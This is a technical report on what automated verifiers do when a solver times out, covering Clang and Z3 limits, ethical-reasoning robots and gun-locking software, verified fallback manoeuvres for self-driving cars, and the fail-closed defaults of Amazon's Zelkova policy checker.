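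The same simulation shows that the default action affects how much time a system needs. The original analyser kept a warning if Z3 timed out on it. Rejecting such warnings instead, with the 15-second limit unchanged, raised the total time from 4.21 hours to 9.34 hours, because after each rejection the analyser went on to the next warning in the group. A designer should choose the limit and the default action together.

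Clang adopted the tight limits, and other teams then found that two identical runs could give different warnings. A query that needs about 300 milliseconds may finish on one run and time out on the next, depending on what else the computer is doing. On slower computers this affected many more queries. Benics describes the decision to go back to the old limit in *Restore the original timeout of 15s*. Nagy (2024), who had approved the tight limits, wrote in the review of that change that they suited one particular computer speed and that this "should have been obvious in hindsight".

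### Clock time and counted steps

The limits that caused this trouble were wall-clock limits, which stop a search after a set amount of real time. The alternative is to stop after a fixed number of solver steps, as Z3's resource limit does. According to the documentation of Dafny, a programming language whose tools use Z3 to prove programs correct, the step count is the same every time if the version of Z3 and the platform are the same, but the time is not. This makes a step limit attractive wherever people need repeatable verdicts. For example, the robot won't refuse a drug it would otherwise dispense just because the computer was slower.

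A step limit can't guarantee a deadline, however, because some steps take much longer than others. *Taming Z3 query times* reports queries that ran for over an hour and barely advanced the counter. Lopes (2020), in *Limit Z3 without timeouts*, explains that this happens because Z3 counts the operations of very different algorithms with one counter. One query may reach the limit while Z3 is still simplifying it, and another only deep in the search.

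Suppose the hospital's solver performs between 1 and 4 million steps a second, depending on the query. A limit of 20 million steps then always meets the 20-second deadline, but it stops queries that run at 4 million steps a second after only 5 seconds. A limit of 80 million gives those queries the full 20 seconds, but lets others run for up to 80. It is probably sensible to use both a step limit and a time limit, with the step limit low enough to end most unsuccessful searches and the time limit ending the rest. Only searches stopped by the step limit are likely to end the same way if rerun, which is another reason to record which limit ended each search.

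The Clang proposal also combined time limits with a step limit, set at 400,000 steps. In a slightly simpler version, 310 groups had a different result from before, mostly because of the time limits. The time limit on single queries accounted for 210, the limit on a group's total time for 49 and the step limit for 51. A reviewer suggested a stricter step limit, so that fewer outcomes would depend on the clock. The engineer replied that this could cut off many more queries and might fit the limit too closely to one set of data. One team also reported differences between runs when only the step limit was active. This doesn't prove Z3's counter is at fault, because the analyser has other sources of randomness.

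Another remedy is to retry the query. In *Retry Z3 crosscheck queries on timeout*, the engineer from Sonar reports about 500 differences between two identical runs with the tight limits, and about 50 to 100 when the analyser retried each timed-out query once. When both methods were allowed the same 900 milliseconds in total, three tries of 300 milliseconds gave 64 differences and a single try gave 69. About 20 differences are normal for reasons unrelated to Z3, so these results don't establish that retrying is better than waiting longer.

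Lean, the proof-checking language, counts "heartbeats". In reply to a question from Dorais (2021) in *Heartbeats*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said that one heartbeat is a thousand small memory allocations. The counter restarts before each command, so a user can keep a long proof within the limit by splitting it into several shorter ones. A limit that restarts this way would be a weakness in a robot. If approving one action takes five queries, each with its own 20-second limit, the whole check can take 100 seconds, so the deadline has to apply to the action rather than to each query.

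Even a wall-clock limit works only if the solver checks it. According to cvc5's *Resource limits* documentation, the solver may overrun its limit on a single check because it checks the clock only at certain points and then continues to a safe stopping place before returning "unknown". A note in Libre-Chip's copy of the Z3 code describes a worse case, in which a 100-millisecond limit expired correctly but the search continued because three loops in one part of Z3 never checked for it. The robot therefore needs a separate timer that calls the nurse after 20 seconds, whatever the solver is doing. The operating system can also stop the solver by force, which is how cvc5's limit on total running time works.

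Designers should also check that the limit they set takes effect. In *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, Robert (2025) describes setting Lean's limit to a million heartbeats in the command and a billion in the file. According to the error message, Lean still stopped at 200,000.

### Different limits for different requests

A single time limit would be wrong for most requests. The 20-second limit is based on a patient whose blood pressure could fall within a minute, but a dose due this evening has no such deadline. Safety requirements for cars already vary in this way. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) lists several safety goals for a self-driving system and gives each its own fault-tolerant time interval and integrity level. The integrity level reflects how likely and how severe the harm would be, and therefore how carefully engineers must build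 the function.

Separating urgency from severity is useful for a prover too, because high stakes don't always call for a long search. A strong opioid for a patient who is comfortable could justify ten minutes of searching and a second opinion from a pharmacist, since a wrong approval is dangerous and the delay does little harm. An emergency drug may be just as dangerous, but the search has to be short, so the hospital must put its effort into the referral, for example by always having somebody with the right training available. A request to reprint a label needs no more than a second or two of searching before the robot asks a person.

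Some quick and reliable method has to sort the requests, such as a list of drugs together with an "urgent" mark on the prescription. If the robot had to prove that a request was urgent, its search for a proof could time out as well.

### Retesting after a change

A limit based on measurements may not hold under conditions different from those in which they were made. A difference in hardware caused the reversal in Clang. A change of software version can matter as much. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) describes a short function on fractions that Dafny 3.13.1 could verify and Dafny 4 couldn't. Even in the older version, adding an unused variable made the proof fail. Small additions to the rules can have similar effects. The engineer from Sonar had a query of about 120 lines that Z3 answered in a few milliseconds. With about ten more lines, Z3 was still running after an hour.

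A hospital could keep a few thousand past requests and rerun them, on the hardware the robot uses, whenever somebody changes the rules, the solver or the computer. The test should compare the verdicts and the number of referrals. A new solver that is faster on average might still time out on a group of requests that the old one handled, and the nurses would notice those referrals before the problem showed up in the average solving time.

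Some fragile queries can also be found before they fail. Like the tool Mariposa, Dafny can repeat each proof in shuffled variants, and its documentation recommends keeping the standard deviation of the step count below 20% of the average. In the documentation's worked example, a proof about converting numbers to another format reached 47%. That proof still succeeds, but if a robot relied on it, the proof could easily fail after the next update. It is also unwise to set a limit just above the slowest successful search, because a harmless change to the rules might push that search over the limit.

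The human part of the calculation needs retesting too. If the hospital moves the nurses' station or cuts the night shift, the 25 seconds may become 40, which would leave only 5 seconds for the search.

### Choices that measurement can't settle

Testing can show how long searches take and how many cases each limit sends to people, but not when harm begins, which is where the whole calculation starts. Jones and colleagues note that car engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but must judge subjectively when the hazardous event starts. They propose a score from 0 to 100 that combines distance, speed, acceleration, traffic and visibility. Engineers deliberately introduce a fault, measure how long the score takes to pass a threshold, and use the shortest time as the interval. This makes the timing much more objective, but people still have to choose the threshold. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances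 and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, a 2021 paper on commercial trucks, says that such subjectivity often prevents the parties from agreeing. A hospital would likewise have to decide how far a patient's blood pressure may fall before it counts as harm. Doctors can describe what each level does to the body, but that doesn't settle how much risk to accept.

The hospital must also decide how often it will tolerate a late response. If nurses respond within 25 seconds in 95% of cases, about two of the 40 daily referrals will be late. To cover 99% of cases, the hospital might have to allow nurses 35 seconds, which would leave 10 seconds for the search and send more cases to the nurses.

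The Clang engineers disagreed about such a choice even though they had plenty of data. The engineer from Sonar considered an analysis that hangs almost as bad as one that crashes, and accepted a few unstable warnings to prevent hangs. Another team used the analyser to decide whether to accept changes to its software, often ran it overnight, and would have accepted almost any slowdown to get stable results. Both positions are reasonable, and more measurements wouldn't have shown that either team's priorities were wrong. The engineer wrote that "picking a threshold is arbitrary" and that the best available course had been to document the choices.

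In a hospital, the choice of time limit also affects different people. A longer search makes the patient wait, while an earlier referral takes up nurses' time, so the choice should not be left to the programmer or the solver's default setting.

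## Prototype robots and vehicles that check an action before taking it

A hospital that sets a time limit must also decide what the robot does when time runs out. Designers of prototypes have made very different choices. Some robots would stop and wait for a person, some guns would stay locked, and some experimental cars carry out a manoeuvre that their software verified a moment earlier.

### Robots that act only on proof

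In their 2006 proposal, Bringsjord and colleagues let a robot act only if a program can prove that the action is ethically permissible. The designers take an ethical code that people have chosen and written in ordinary English, and translate it into a deontic logic, which has symbols for concepts such as obligation and permission. They also give the program general truths, such as the fact that "later than" is transitive, and local facts, such as a hospital's floor plan.

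The robots must take only permissible actions, and they must perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, except where the available actions tie or conflict. The second condition matters for time-outs because a robot can violate it by doing nothing.

If automated methods don't produce a verdict, the robots "must consult humans", and they pause until a team of overseers settles the matter. The overseers get an interactive reasoning tool that lets them send queries to provers and model finders and use the answers in their own arguments. A pharmacist could use it to split a hard query into easier ones, for example by asking whether the drug would be authorised if the prescription were less than a day old.

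Bringsjord and colleagues also want proofs that the overseers can read. They reject resolution for this purpose as "generally impenetrable to human beings" and choose natural deduction, in which the reasoner makes an assumption, draws consequences from it and then discharges it, much as mathematicians do. An unresolved case has no finished proof to read, so readability helps mainly with the smaller questions that the overseers ask along the way. They say they find Vampire the most useful prover, but it relies on resolution, so a working system would probably have to translate its proofs.

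### Two patients in intensive care

Their worked example is set in a hospital in 2020, then 14 years in the future. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive medicine. R1 could end the life support so that five people on waiting lists can have the patient's organs, and R2 could delay the pain medicine to save the hospital money.

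The best outcome is that neither robot does this. Bringsjord and colleagues ask whether that outcome provably follows from each of four ethical codes.

| Code | R1 ought to | R2 ought to | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End the life support | (no rule) | No |
| O | (no rule) | Not delay the medicine | No |
| J* | End the life support | Delay the medicine | No |
| O* | Not end the life support | Not delay the medicine | Yes |

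Code O looks humane but fails because it contains no rule for R1. A hospital would find this gap if it ran these queries before installing the code.

The three "no" answers are refutations, not time-outs. Bringsjord and colleagues write "not provable" only when someone has found a situation in which the rules hold and the conclusion fails, so their design needs a model finder as well as a prover. The example, which they implemented in software, has two actions and a handful of rules. It shows that the method can work, but not how often a real hospital's queries would time out.

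The deontic logic in the example is decidable, but it can't express a rule about every robot and every human. Bringsjord and colleagues note that even the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human, needs a more expressive logic. They expect realistic codes to require combinations of logics encoded in first-order logic, and they list speed among the problems that threaten their approach. The guarantee that every search ends would therefore probably not hold in a hospital.

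### Suspension and a patient in pain

Suppose both robots' checks time out and both robots suspend their behaviour. R1's patient is probably fine, as long as the life-support machine runs without the robot. R2's patient gets no pain medicine until somebody comes, which is what code O* is meant to prevent. The patient is in pain even if one could argue that a suspended robot hasn't "delayed" anything because it made no choice to.

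Under the rule of acting only on proof, whether R2 gives the medicine or delays it depends on which of the two the programmer happened to treat as the action. If R2 checks whether it may give the medicine and the check times out, the rule forbids giving it. If R2 instead checks whether it may delay the medicine and that check times out, the rule forbids delaying it.

If R2 suspends every action, it also stops monitoring the patient's breathing and may leave other patients without care. Suspending only the disputed action would do less harm. A clinician could also approve a fallback in advance, such as a modest dose of an ordinary painkiller that R2 may give while it waits. The 2006 proposal includes nothing like this, but vehicle engineers have developed the idea in detail.

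### A gun that stays locked

In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) apply the same general approach to a far more urgent decision, proposing software that locks a gun when firing it would be unethical. They tested the reasoning in two simulations, one in which an attacker tries to begin a mass shooting and one in which police shoot the attacker to save four officers.

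The software starts from a general prohibition. Killing people prevents them from achieving any of their future goals, and the rules forbid this unless an exception applies. The exception is the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle that philosophers use to justify self-defence. In the version used here, it permits a harmful action if all of these hold:

- The action is not forbidden in itself.
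- Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
- The person intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not the means of achieving the good ones.
- The person would rather not have to do it.

Once the software has proved that the shot falls under the prohibition, it tries to prove that the exception applies. If it can't, the gun stays locked.

This design treats failure to prove something as a "no", which logic programmers call negation as failure. People read railway timetables this way. If no train is listed at 3:10, they conclude that there isn't one. That is sound because the timetable is supposed to list every train and a reader can get to the end of it. A prover for an expressive logic may never finish its search. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola note in a companion paper, *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems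 in multi-agent environments* (2021), that provability is undecidable in their calculi because these include first-order logic. In practice, therefore, "the software can't prove an exception" has to mean that it hasn't found a proof yet.

On an ordinary laptop, the prover took less than a second to prove that the attacker's gun must lock and three seconds to prove that the police officer's gun must not.

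Now suppose the designers allow two seconds. The attacker's gun locks, as it should, but the officer's gun locks too, because the proof that would release it needs another second. Changing the default doesn't solve this. If the software released every gun when it hadn't settled the exception within two seconds, it would release the officer's gun but could also release the attacker's, since a search for an exception that doesn't exist may still be running. If the software has proved the prohibition in both cases by then but has not proved an exception in either, no default can lock one gun and release the other.

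A five-second limit would give the right result in both simulations, but the officer would have to wait three seconds while somebody else was shooting. The real delay would be longer, because in the simulations the prover started with the relevant facts already written as formulas. Bringsjord and colleagues say that such a system would also have to find out what the person holding the gun intends, which would take time. But they hadn't optimised anything by hand, and a better prover might need only a fraction of the time. Two simulations are too few to establish how long such proofs usually take.

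The order of the two times is probably not an accident, though. To prove an exception, the software has to establish all of the exception's conditions as well as whatever it needs for the general rule. If exceptions usually take longer to prove than the prohibitions they limit, a short time limit makes the rules stricter than intended for people with an unusual but good reason to act. In a hospital, for example, the software might run out of time to prove the exception that permits a double dose in an emergency.

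Giving the prover more time can only add conclusions in ordinary proofs, but under negation as failure it may also require the software to withdraw a conclusion that rested on not having found something. If the software reported at two seconds that the officer's shot was unethical, it would have to retract the report at three seconds. It should instead record that it found no exception within two seconds, which remains true.

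The companion paper avoids some of these problems by leaving the decision to people. In its scenario, a military squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack. Drones and a radar unit send conflicting reports, and the software weighs them and advises the squad. Reasoning about each of the four reports took 2.87 to 3.82 seconds, for a total of about 13 seconds.

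The radar unit has found people who seem to be assembling a weapon, which lowers the case against the attack to the weakest of four levels. The last report, from a repaired drone looking through a window, shows that they are civilians with a car engine and raises the case against the attack to the third level. If the software had run out of time before processing this report, the squad would have received a much weaker warning. As long as people know that a check is unfinished, the building is at least left standing while they decide.

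### LogiKEy and the case for an undecidable logic

LogiKEy, a framework by Benzmüller and colleagues, has three layers. The first contains logics, the second contains laws or ethical theories written in those logics, and the third applies these laws or theories to a machine such as a car or a smart home. In the intended design, an ordinary AI planner proposes actions, and a separate ethical reasoner assesses at least the most critical ones before the machine carries them out. This assessment doesn't require information about how the planner arrived at its proposals.

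All of this runs in higher-order logic, in which "every" and "some" can apply to properties as well as to objects. Benzmüller and colleagues expect sceptics to object that higher-order logic is undecidable. They reply that researchers still disagree about which deontic logic is best, so a designer needs to be able to try several. Higher-order logic can define many of them, and one definition took only about 30 lines.

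They also argue that writing a decidable problem in higher-order logic doesn't make it undecidable. Their translation turns a decidable query into one in a decidable part of higher-order logic, and the provers pass such queries to specialised solvers. If this works as intended, a designer risks an endless search only when the rules use the extra expressiveness of higher-order logic.

Their third, practical argument is that undecidability often did not hinder experiments in their case studies. This is good evidence about design work, where a researcher who gets no answer in 20 seconds can rewrite the rules and try again. It is weaker evidence about a robot on a night shift, which has to decide what to do even when its query goes unanswered.

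One of the case studies shows why the choice of logic matters. It concerns four statements about personal data, partly based on the European Union's data protection law:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them (for example, because of an agreement with the customer).
4. The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

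A person sees no conflict here and would conclude that the company must erase Peter's data. In standard deontic logic, the simplest and best-known one, however, the statements contradict each other. The company ought to process the data lawfully and ought to keep lawfully processed data, so it ought to keep Peter's data. But statements 2 and 4 imply that it ought to erase them. A prover found the contradiction within a few milliseconds. Because any statement follows from a contradiction, the tools also proved that somebody ought to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case.

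This is much worse than a time-out for a robot that acts on proofs, because the robot could justify any action. Bringsjord and colleagues described the same kind of difficulty in 2006, using the example of a surgeon who fails to perform an operation, and listed it as an open problem for their approach.

Benzmüller and colleagues then repeated the test in a logic that can express what ought to happen given some circumstance. In that logic, keeping the data is best if the processing was lawful, and erasing them is best if it wasn't, so the two obligations no longer clash. The model finder Nitpick found a situation that satisfies all four statements, which proves that they are consistent. The provers looked for a contradiction and timed out after 20 seconds, which alone would not have shown whether the statements were consistent.

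The combination doesn't always work. In a master's thesis that used the same methods, Meder tried a logic of actions over time, and the model finder, Nitpick, returned no result. Nitpick looks only for finite situations, and every situation that satisfies this logic is infinite. The hospital robot had the same trouble because of a correctable mistake in rule 2, but Meder's problem came from the logic itself, so correcting the hospital's rules would not help.

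Benzmüller and colleagues leave deployment to future research. Their steps for the application layer include choosing an architecture, installing the reasoner and testing it, first offline and then in practice. None of these steps determines what the machine does if the reasoner doesn't answer, or who then decides. They suggest that a very general moral principle, which they took from the philosopher Alan Gewirth and formalised, could constrain a machine when no other rule applies. That would deal with a missing rule, but not with a reasoner that has run out of time, because applying another principle means starting another search.

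Recent work has applied LogiKEy to other problems. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) uses it to check the reasoning of language models under interchangeable logics. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) uses it in education, with a tool that draws Nitpick's counterexamples as labelled diagrams. Such diagrams might also help a nurse or pharmacist see why a permission doesn't follow, but only if the model finder has found a counterexample.

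### Cars that always have a verified way out

Self-driving cars have much less time than a hospital robot and can rarely stop to ask at speed. Engineers have therefore made sure the car already has an acceptable manoeuvre available whenever a check fails. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety layer that works on top of any motion planner and checks each planned manoeuvre while the car is driving. Its goal is "legal safety", meaning the car never causes an accident as long as everybody else follows the traffic rules.

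Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, explain the method step by step. In each planning cycle, the software does the following:

1. It takes the path that the ordinary planner wants to follow.
2. It calculates every place that other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last point on the path from which the car can still be sure of avoiding a collision.
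4. From that point, it plans an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.

The car may follow the new path only if all of this succeeds, and only as far as the point found in step 3. If it hasn't verified another plan by then, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre.

An argument by induction shows that the car always has a safe option. It starts at a standstill, which is safe. In every later cycle, either the software verifies a new plan or the car continues with the previous one, which already includes a verified emergency manoeuvre. The car therefore follows a verified plan even when the new plan is dangerous or the solver has failed to find a solution that exists.

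The check is also a much easier problem than searching for a proof in first-order logic. The software compares areas of road and solves optimisation problems that solvers handle quickly and reliably. On average, prediction took 20.1 milliseconds and planning took 16.1. Together, that is enough time for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel about half a metre. The software is this fast partly because it simplifies the problem. For example, it deliberately leaves some safe states out of the set it calculates, so it sometimes rejects a safe path.

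Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In one, they replaced the ordinary planner with one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated towards a foam car in its lane, and an emergency manoeuvre stopped it just short of the foam car. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in ahead and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

They also recorded human drivers on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the checks on the recordings afterwards. In the drive with the most failures, the software verified 6,056 of 6,157 plans and failed to verify 101. Pek and Althoff examined each failure by hand. They give the causes as percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

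| Cause | Failed checks | Was the situation really unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Information about the surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The software lacked the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The solver failed to find a manoeuvre | 14 | No |
| A vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

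The 14 solver failures are the closest equivalent to a prover's time-outs. Pek and Althoff think numerical errors were the likely cause. The solver failed in only about one in 440 checks, but the software checks several plans a second. The drives lasted 23 minutes on average, so referring each failure to the driver would have meant an interruption about every 100 seconds, with very little time to take over. With a stored manoeuvre, nobody has to respond. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%, after which the software could verify a new plan and the car could continue.

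A car can also use the result of an unfinished check. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a coarse model that overestimates where other road users could go. If the plan is safe under this model, the check is finished. If not, the software refines the model while time remains, and may then find that the plan is safe. Whenever time runs out, it has a cautious answer. A hospital robot could similarly start by looking for the request in a short list of standing prescriptions, which takes a very short, fixed time, and run the prover only if the request isn't there.

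*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) extends the idea to software that chooses between several driving behaviours. Each behaviour has to supply an emergency manoeuvre with its plan, and a separate program checks that the manoeuvre avoids collisions under worst-case assumptions. The car can use this manoeuvre if something fails or the situation becomes too risky. Whoever adds a behaviour must therefore provide a fallback, which seems a good rule for hospitals too. They could require anyone who adds a rule for a new drug to state what the robot should do if the check doesn't finish.

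### A simple system behind a complex one

The general pattern is older than these cars. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) describes as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The University of Illinois paper *Simplicity to Control Complexity* explains that the architecture has a complex subsystem that performs well but is less reliable, a simple subsystem that performs less well but is highly reliable, and a switch. The complex subsystem is in control as long as its output passes a safety check; otherwise, the simple one takes over.

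Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* also compares this with building several different versions of a complex system. According to Foo's summary of the paper, dividing the available effort between versions can make a system either more or less reliable, and a simple core that ensures the critical functions matters most. The same applies to provers, because every prover in a portfolio can time out on the same query, and the robot must still do something.

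In the hospital, the prover would be the complex subsystem. The simple subsystem could be a table that lists what the robot may do for each patient if a check times out. For R2's patient, the entry might be the modest dose of an ordinary painkiller that a clinician approved at the start of the shift. A timer would have to switch from the prover to the table while the painkiller could still help, just as the car has to begin its emergency manoeuvre before it is too late to brake.

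A clinician still has to judge whether the painkiller is acceptable, and may get it wrong. But the clinician has time to read the patient's record and think, instead of having 25 seconds to decide after an alarm.

### When no default is safe

These systems have very different defaults, and each default is dangerous in some circumstances.

| System | What it does without a verdict | When this can cause serious harm |
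|---|---|---|
| Hospital robots (Bringsjord and colleagues, 2006) | Suspend their behaviour and consult people | The patient needs the robot to act |
| Gun software (Bringsjord and colleagues, 2021) | Keeps the gun locked if it has proved the prohibition but no exception | The person holding the gun has a good reason to fire |
| LogiKEy (Benzmüller and colleagues) | Left to whoever deploys it | Depends on that choice |
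| Self-driving car (Pek and Althoff) | Continues with the last verified manoeuvre | Somebody else breaks the traffic rules, or the sensors miss something |
| Simplex (Crenshaw) | Hands control to the simple subsystem | The simple subsystem can no longer recover |

The car's default is the most dependable of these, largely because a car stopped in a suitable place can stay there. Few fallbacks in a hospital last that long. R2 can give its patient only a limited number of doses of the ordinary painkiller, and the pain may get worse in the meantime. A person still has to respond, but the stored action gives them more time to do so.

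A car is in an inevitable collision state when every manoeuvre still open to it ends in a crash. Pek and Althoff's method keeps the car out of such states, but only if its assumptions about sensors and other people's behaviour hold. A manoeuvre the method approves can still end in a crash if another driver breaks the rules, though Pek and Althoff note that one can then show that the other driver was responsible.

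The method's main lesson for other machines is that protection has to come before harm is unavoidable. A better default can't help a car that is already in an inevitable collision state, so the software checks beforehand that the next stretch of road won't lead to one. A hospital could apply the same rule to R2 by requiring a clinician to approve a fallback before R2 takes sole charge of a patient, and by calling somebody well before the last permitted dose.

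The gun has no obvious equivalent. Keeping it locked can lead to deaths, and so can releasing it, and the software has no third action to store. The police could issue guns that never lock, but then the software would no longer check any shots. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues strongly recommended against using robots in life-or-death situations where nobody can state the governing ethical principles. It would make sense to extend this advice to situations where people can state the principles but can't name an acceptable action for the seconds when a prover is still applying them.

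## What deployed services do when a check runs out of time

Companies run logical checks on a far larger scale than any robot prototype does, and a time-out can affect their customers. The best-documented example is Zelkova, a program that Amazon's cloud computing business uses to analyse access policies, the rules customers set for who may read or change their data. Zelkova went from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years.

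Zelkova checks what a policy would allow across all possible requests, such as whether strangers could read a file, and these checks can take too long. When somebody tries to open the file, a separate authorisation engine decides that one request by comparing it with the relevant policies.

### From an access policy to a solver query

An access policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain requests. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and no statement denies it. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, use the example of a folder for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. If $p$ is the person asking and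 $r$ is the file, the two policies become

$$X = (p = \text{student} \land r = \text{exam}) \lor (p = \text{assistant} \land (r = \text{exam} \lor r = \text{answers})),$$

$$Y = (r \text{ is in the folder}) \land \lnot (p = \text{student} \land r = \text{answers}).$$

An SMT solver checks whether Y allows everything that X allows by searching for a request that satisfies $X \land \lnot Y$. No such request exists, so Y allows everything that X does. The opposite search, for $Y \land \lnot X$, easily finds a request. One example is a stranger's request to read the answers, which Y allows because it denies them only to people identified as students.

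Such mistakes are hard to spot by looking for suspicious patterns in the text. In another example from Backes and colleagues, a message queue should accept messages from only one source. The condition requires every source listed in a message to be the permitted one, but a message that lists no source also meets it, so anyone can send one.

Zelkova checks whether a policy is public in a similar way. It removes the parts of the policy that cover trusted parties, then uses the solver to search for a request that the rest would allow. The policy is public if the solver finds one, and not public if the solver proves that none exists.

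Policies can contain wildcards, such as a star that stands for any number of characters, and these make the problem PSPACE-complete. It is still decidable, but real solvers don't always finish. Two general solvers, Z3 and CVC4, failed to determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see there is none, because the first star in the second pattern can match the extra "b". Amazon therefore wrote a third solver, Z3Automata, with a complete method for such patterns. Zelkova runs the solvers as a portfolio. Of a million questions for which a matching request existed, Z3Automata was the fastest on only 525, but the other two would often never have finished those.

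In 2018, Zelkova answered 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds.

### Why a timed-out bucket counts as public

In 2022, Amazon required Zelkova to answer within 30 seconds, after which its solvers stop. According to Backes and colleagues, Zelkova then returns "unknown", and the service that sent the query has to choose a default action.

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps customers' files in containers called buckets. A feature called Block Public Access stops customers from accidentally opening a bucket to the whole internet. If the check on a bucket times out, the feature treats the bucket as public and restricts access to it, because a bucket is supposed to count as "not public" only if a solver has proved it. This fail-closed rule also locks out people who should have access. Some internet-connected devices rely on the same checks, and Amazon gives the example of a smart lock whose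 owner could be shut out of their home because a solver ran out of time.

After a time-out, "public" may often be the right guess. Backes and colleagues report that, in their experience, when no forbidden request exists, the simple parts of the formula always rule it out, and the general solvers handle those parts quickly. The hard queries tended to be ones where such a request does exist. If that is still true, a time-out makes it more likely that the policy is public. But not every time-out means the policy is public, because solvers differ and one may time out on a bucket that another has already proved safe.

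The cautious default also depends on the question. Amazon's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, uses Zelkova to check that a new customer's policy grants the permissions the service needs. If that check times out, the cautious default is to assume that a permission is missing, because otherwise the customer might believe GuardDuty was working when it wasn't. No single default would suit both services, so it makes sense for Zelkova to return "unknown" and let each service set its own.

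The effect of a timeout also depends on when the check runs. When a customer attaches a new policy to a bucket, the check runs while the customer waits. A refusal then is annoying, but the customer has the policy open and can simplify it. If a later check of an old policy times out, the customer may find out only when a program that has worked for years stops working.

### An upgrade that created new time-outs

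Amazon discovered how this could happen when it tried to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, which it wanted because cvc5 can write out proofs for another program to check. Amazon can easily verify a "public" verdict because it comes with an example of a forbidden request. But a "not public" verdict means that no such request exists, so without a proof Amazon has to trust the solver.

Before replacing CVC4 with a new solver, Amazon compared the two on about 15,000 of Zelkova's queries, chosen from those that take between 1 and 30 seconds. The new solver settled some queries on which CVC4 had timed out, but it timed out on others that CVC4 had settled. In production, any of these new time-outs could have locked a customer out of a bucket even though the customer had changed no settings. Amazon decided that even one such case was unacceptable, however many old time-outs the upgrade removed.

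The engineers fixed the fault behind some new time-outs, but CVC4 was still about twice as fast as cvc5 on many of the easier queries, which CVC4 finished in around a second. Amazon then kept CVC4 and added a newer version of cvc5 alongside it. With both running, the service can still settle every query that CVC4 could, as long as each solver gets as much computing power as before.

The larger portfolio has drawbacks besides the extra computing. If somebody finds a bug in an old solver, Amazon has to repair a version that its developers may have moved on from. The service also uses whichever answer arrives first, so it can accept a wrong answer before a slower solver returns the right one. Adding solvers therefore reduces time-outs but adds possible sources of error, unless something checks the proofs, which also takes time.

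The next version of cvc5 was again faster on some queries and slower on others, so Amazon faced the same choice. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) lists a portfolio that still includes CVC4, along with cvc5, Z3 and a solver called NFA2SAT.

Another possible remedy, similar to storing proofs, is to keep the old verdict for any policy that hasn't changed. But this would also preserve the old solver's mistakes, and a verdict can become outdated if the definition of "public" changes, as Amazon's has.

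### Making the question fit into three seconds

The change concerned internet addresses. A company can own millions of addresses, so a policy that admits millions isn't necessarily public. Amazon decided to call a policy public if it admits more than 16,777,216 addresses, the size of the largest block that a single organisation owns. Applying that rule meant counting solutions, which SMT solvers aren't built to do, and none could do it exactly within a few seconds.

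D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, avoid most of the counting by grouping the addresses that a policy treats alike. In a simplified version of their example, a policy admits Alice from addresses beginning with 14 or 15, admits Bob from addresses beginning with 20 or 21, and denies everything that begins with 14. Each first number covers 16,777,216 addresses. The method works like this:

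1. Sort the 67 million addresses into three groups: those that begin with 14, those that begin with 15, and those that begin with 20 or 21.
2. Pick one address from each group, since the policy treats all the others in the group the same way.
3. Ask the solver, in a single query, whether the groups that the policy admits add up to more than the limit.

The policy admits the second and third groups, which contain about 50 million addresses, so it is public. Since NFA2SAT can't combine arithmetic with text patterns, D'Antoni and colleagues also wrote a version without addition, which lists in advance the combinations of groups that exceed the limit. Every solver in the portfolio can attempt this version.

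The application required an answer within 3 seconds. The method met this limit for 99.999% of 700,000 policies that mention internet addresses, which is all but about seven of them.

### Verdicts that can't be combined

Barnett and colleagues describe a second verifier, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, which Amazon built on top of Zelkova because several policies often govern the same request. For example, Ace, a user in account 111, can read photos in a bucket owned by account 222 if the bucket's policy gives account 111 access and account 111's own policy passes that access on to Ace.

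Checking each policy separately isn't enough for Zelkova to determine whether Ace's request will be granted. Ace's policy allows the request, but the bucket's policy doesn't on its own, because it names the account and not Ace. The separate results would be the same if the bucket had no policy, yet the authorisation engine grants the request in one case and refuses it in the other. No rule for combining the two results can be right in both cases, so the new verifier encodes all the policies in one formula.

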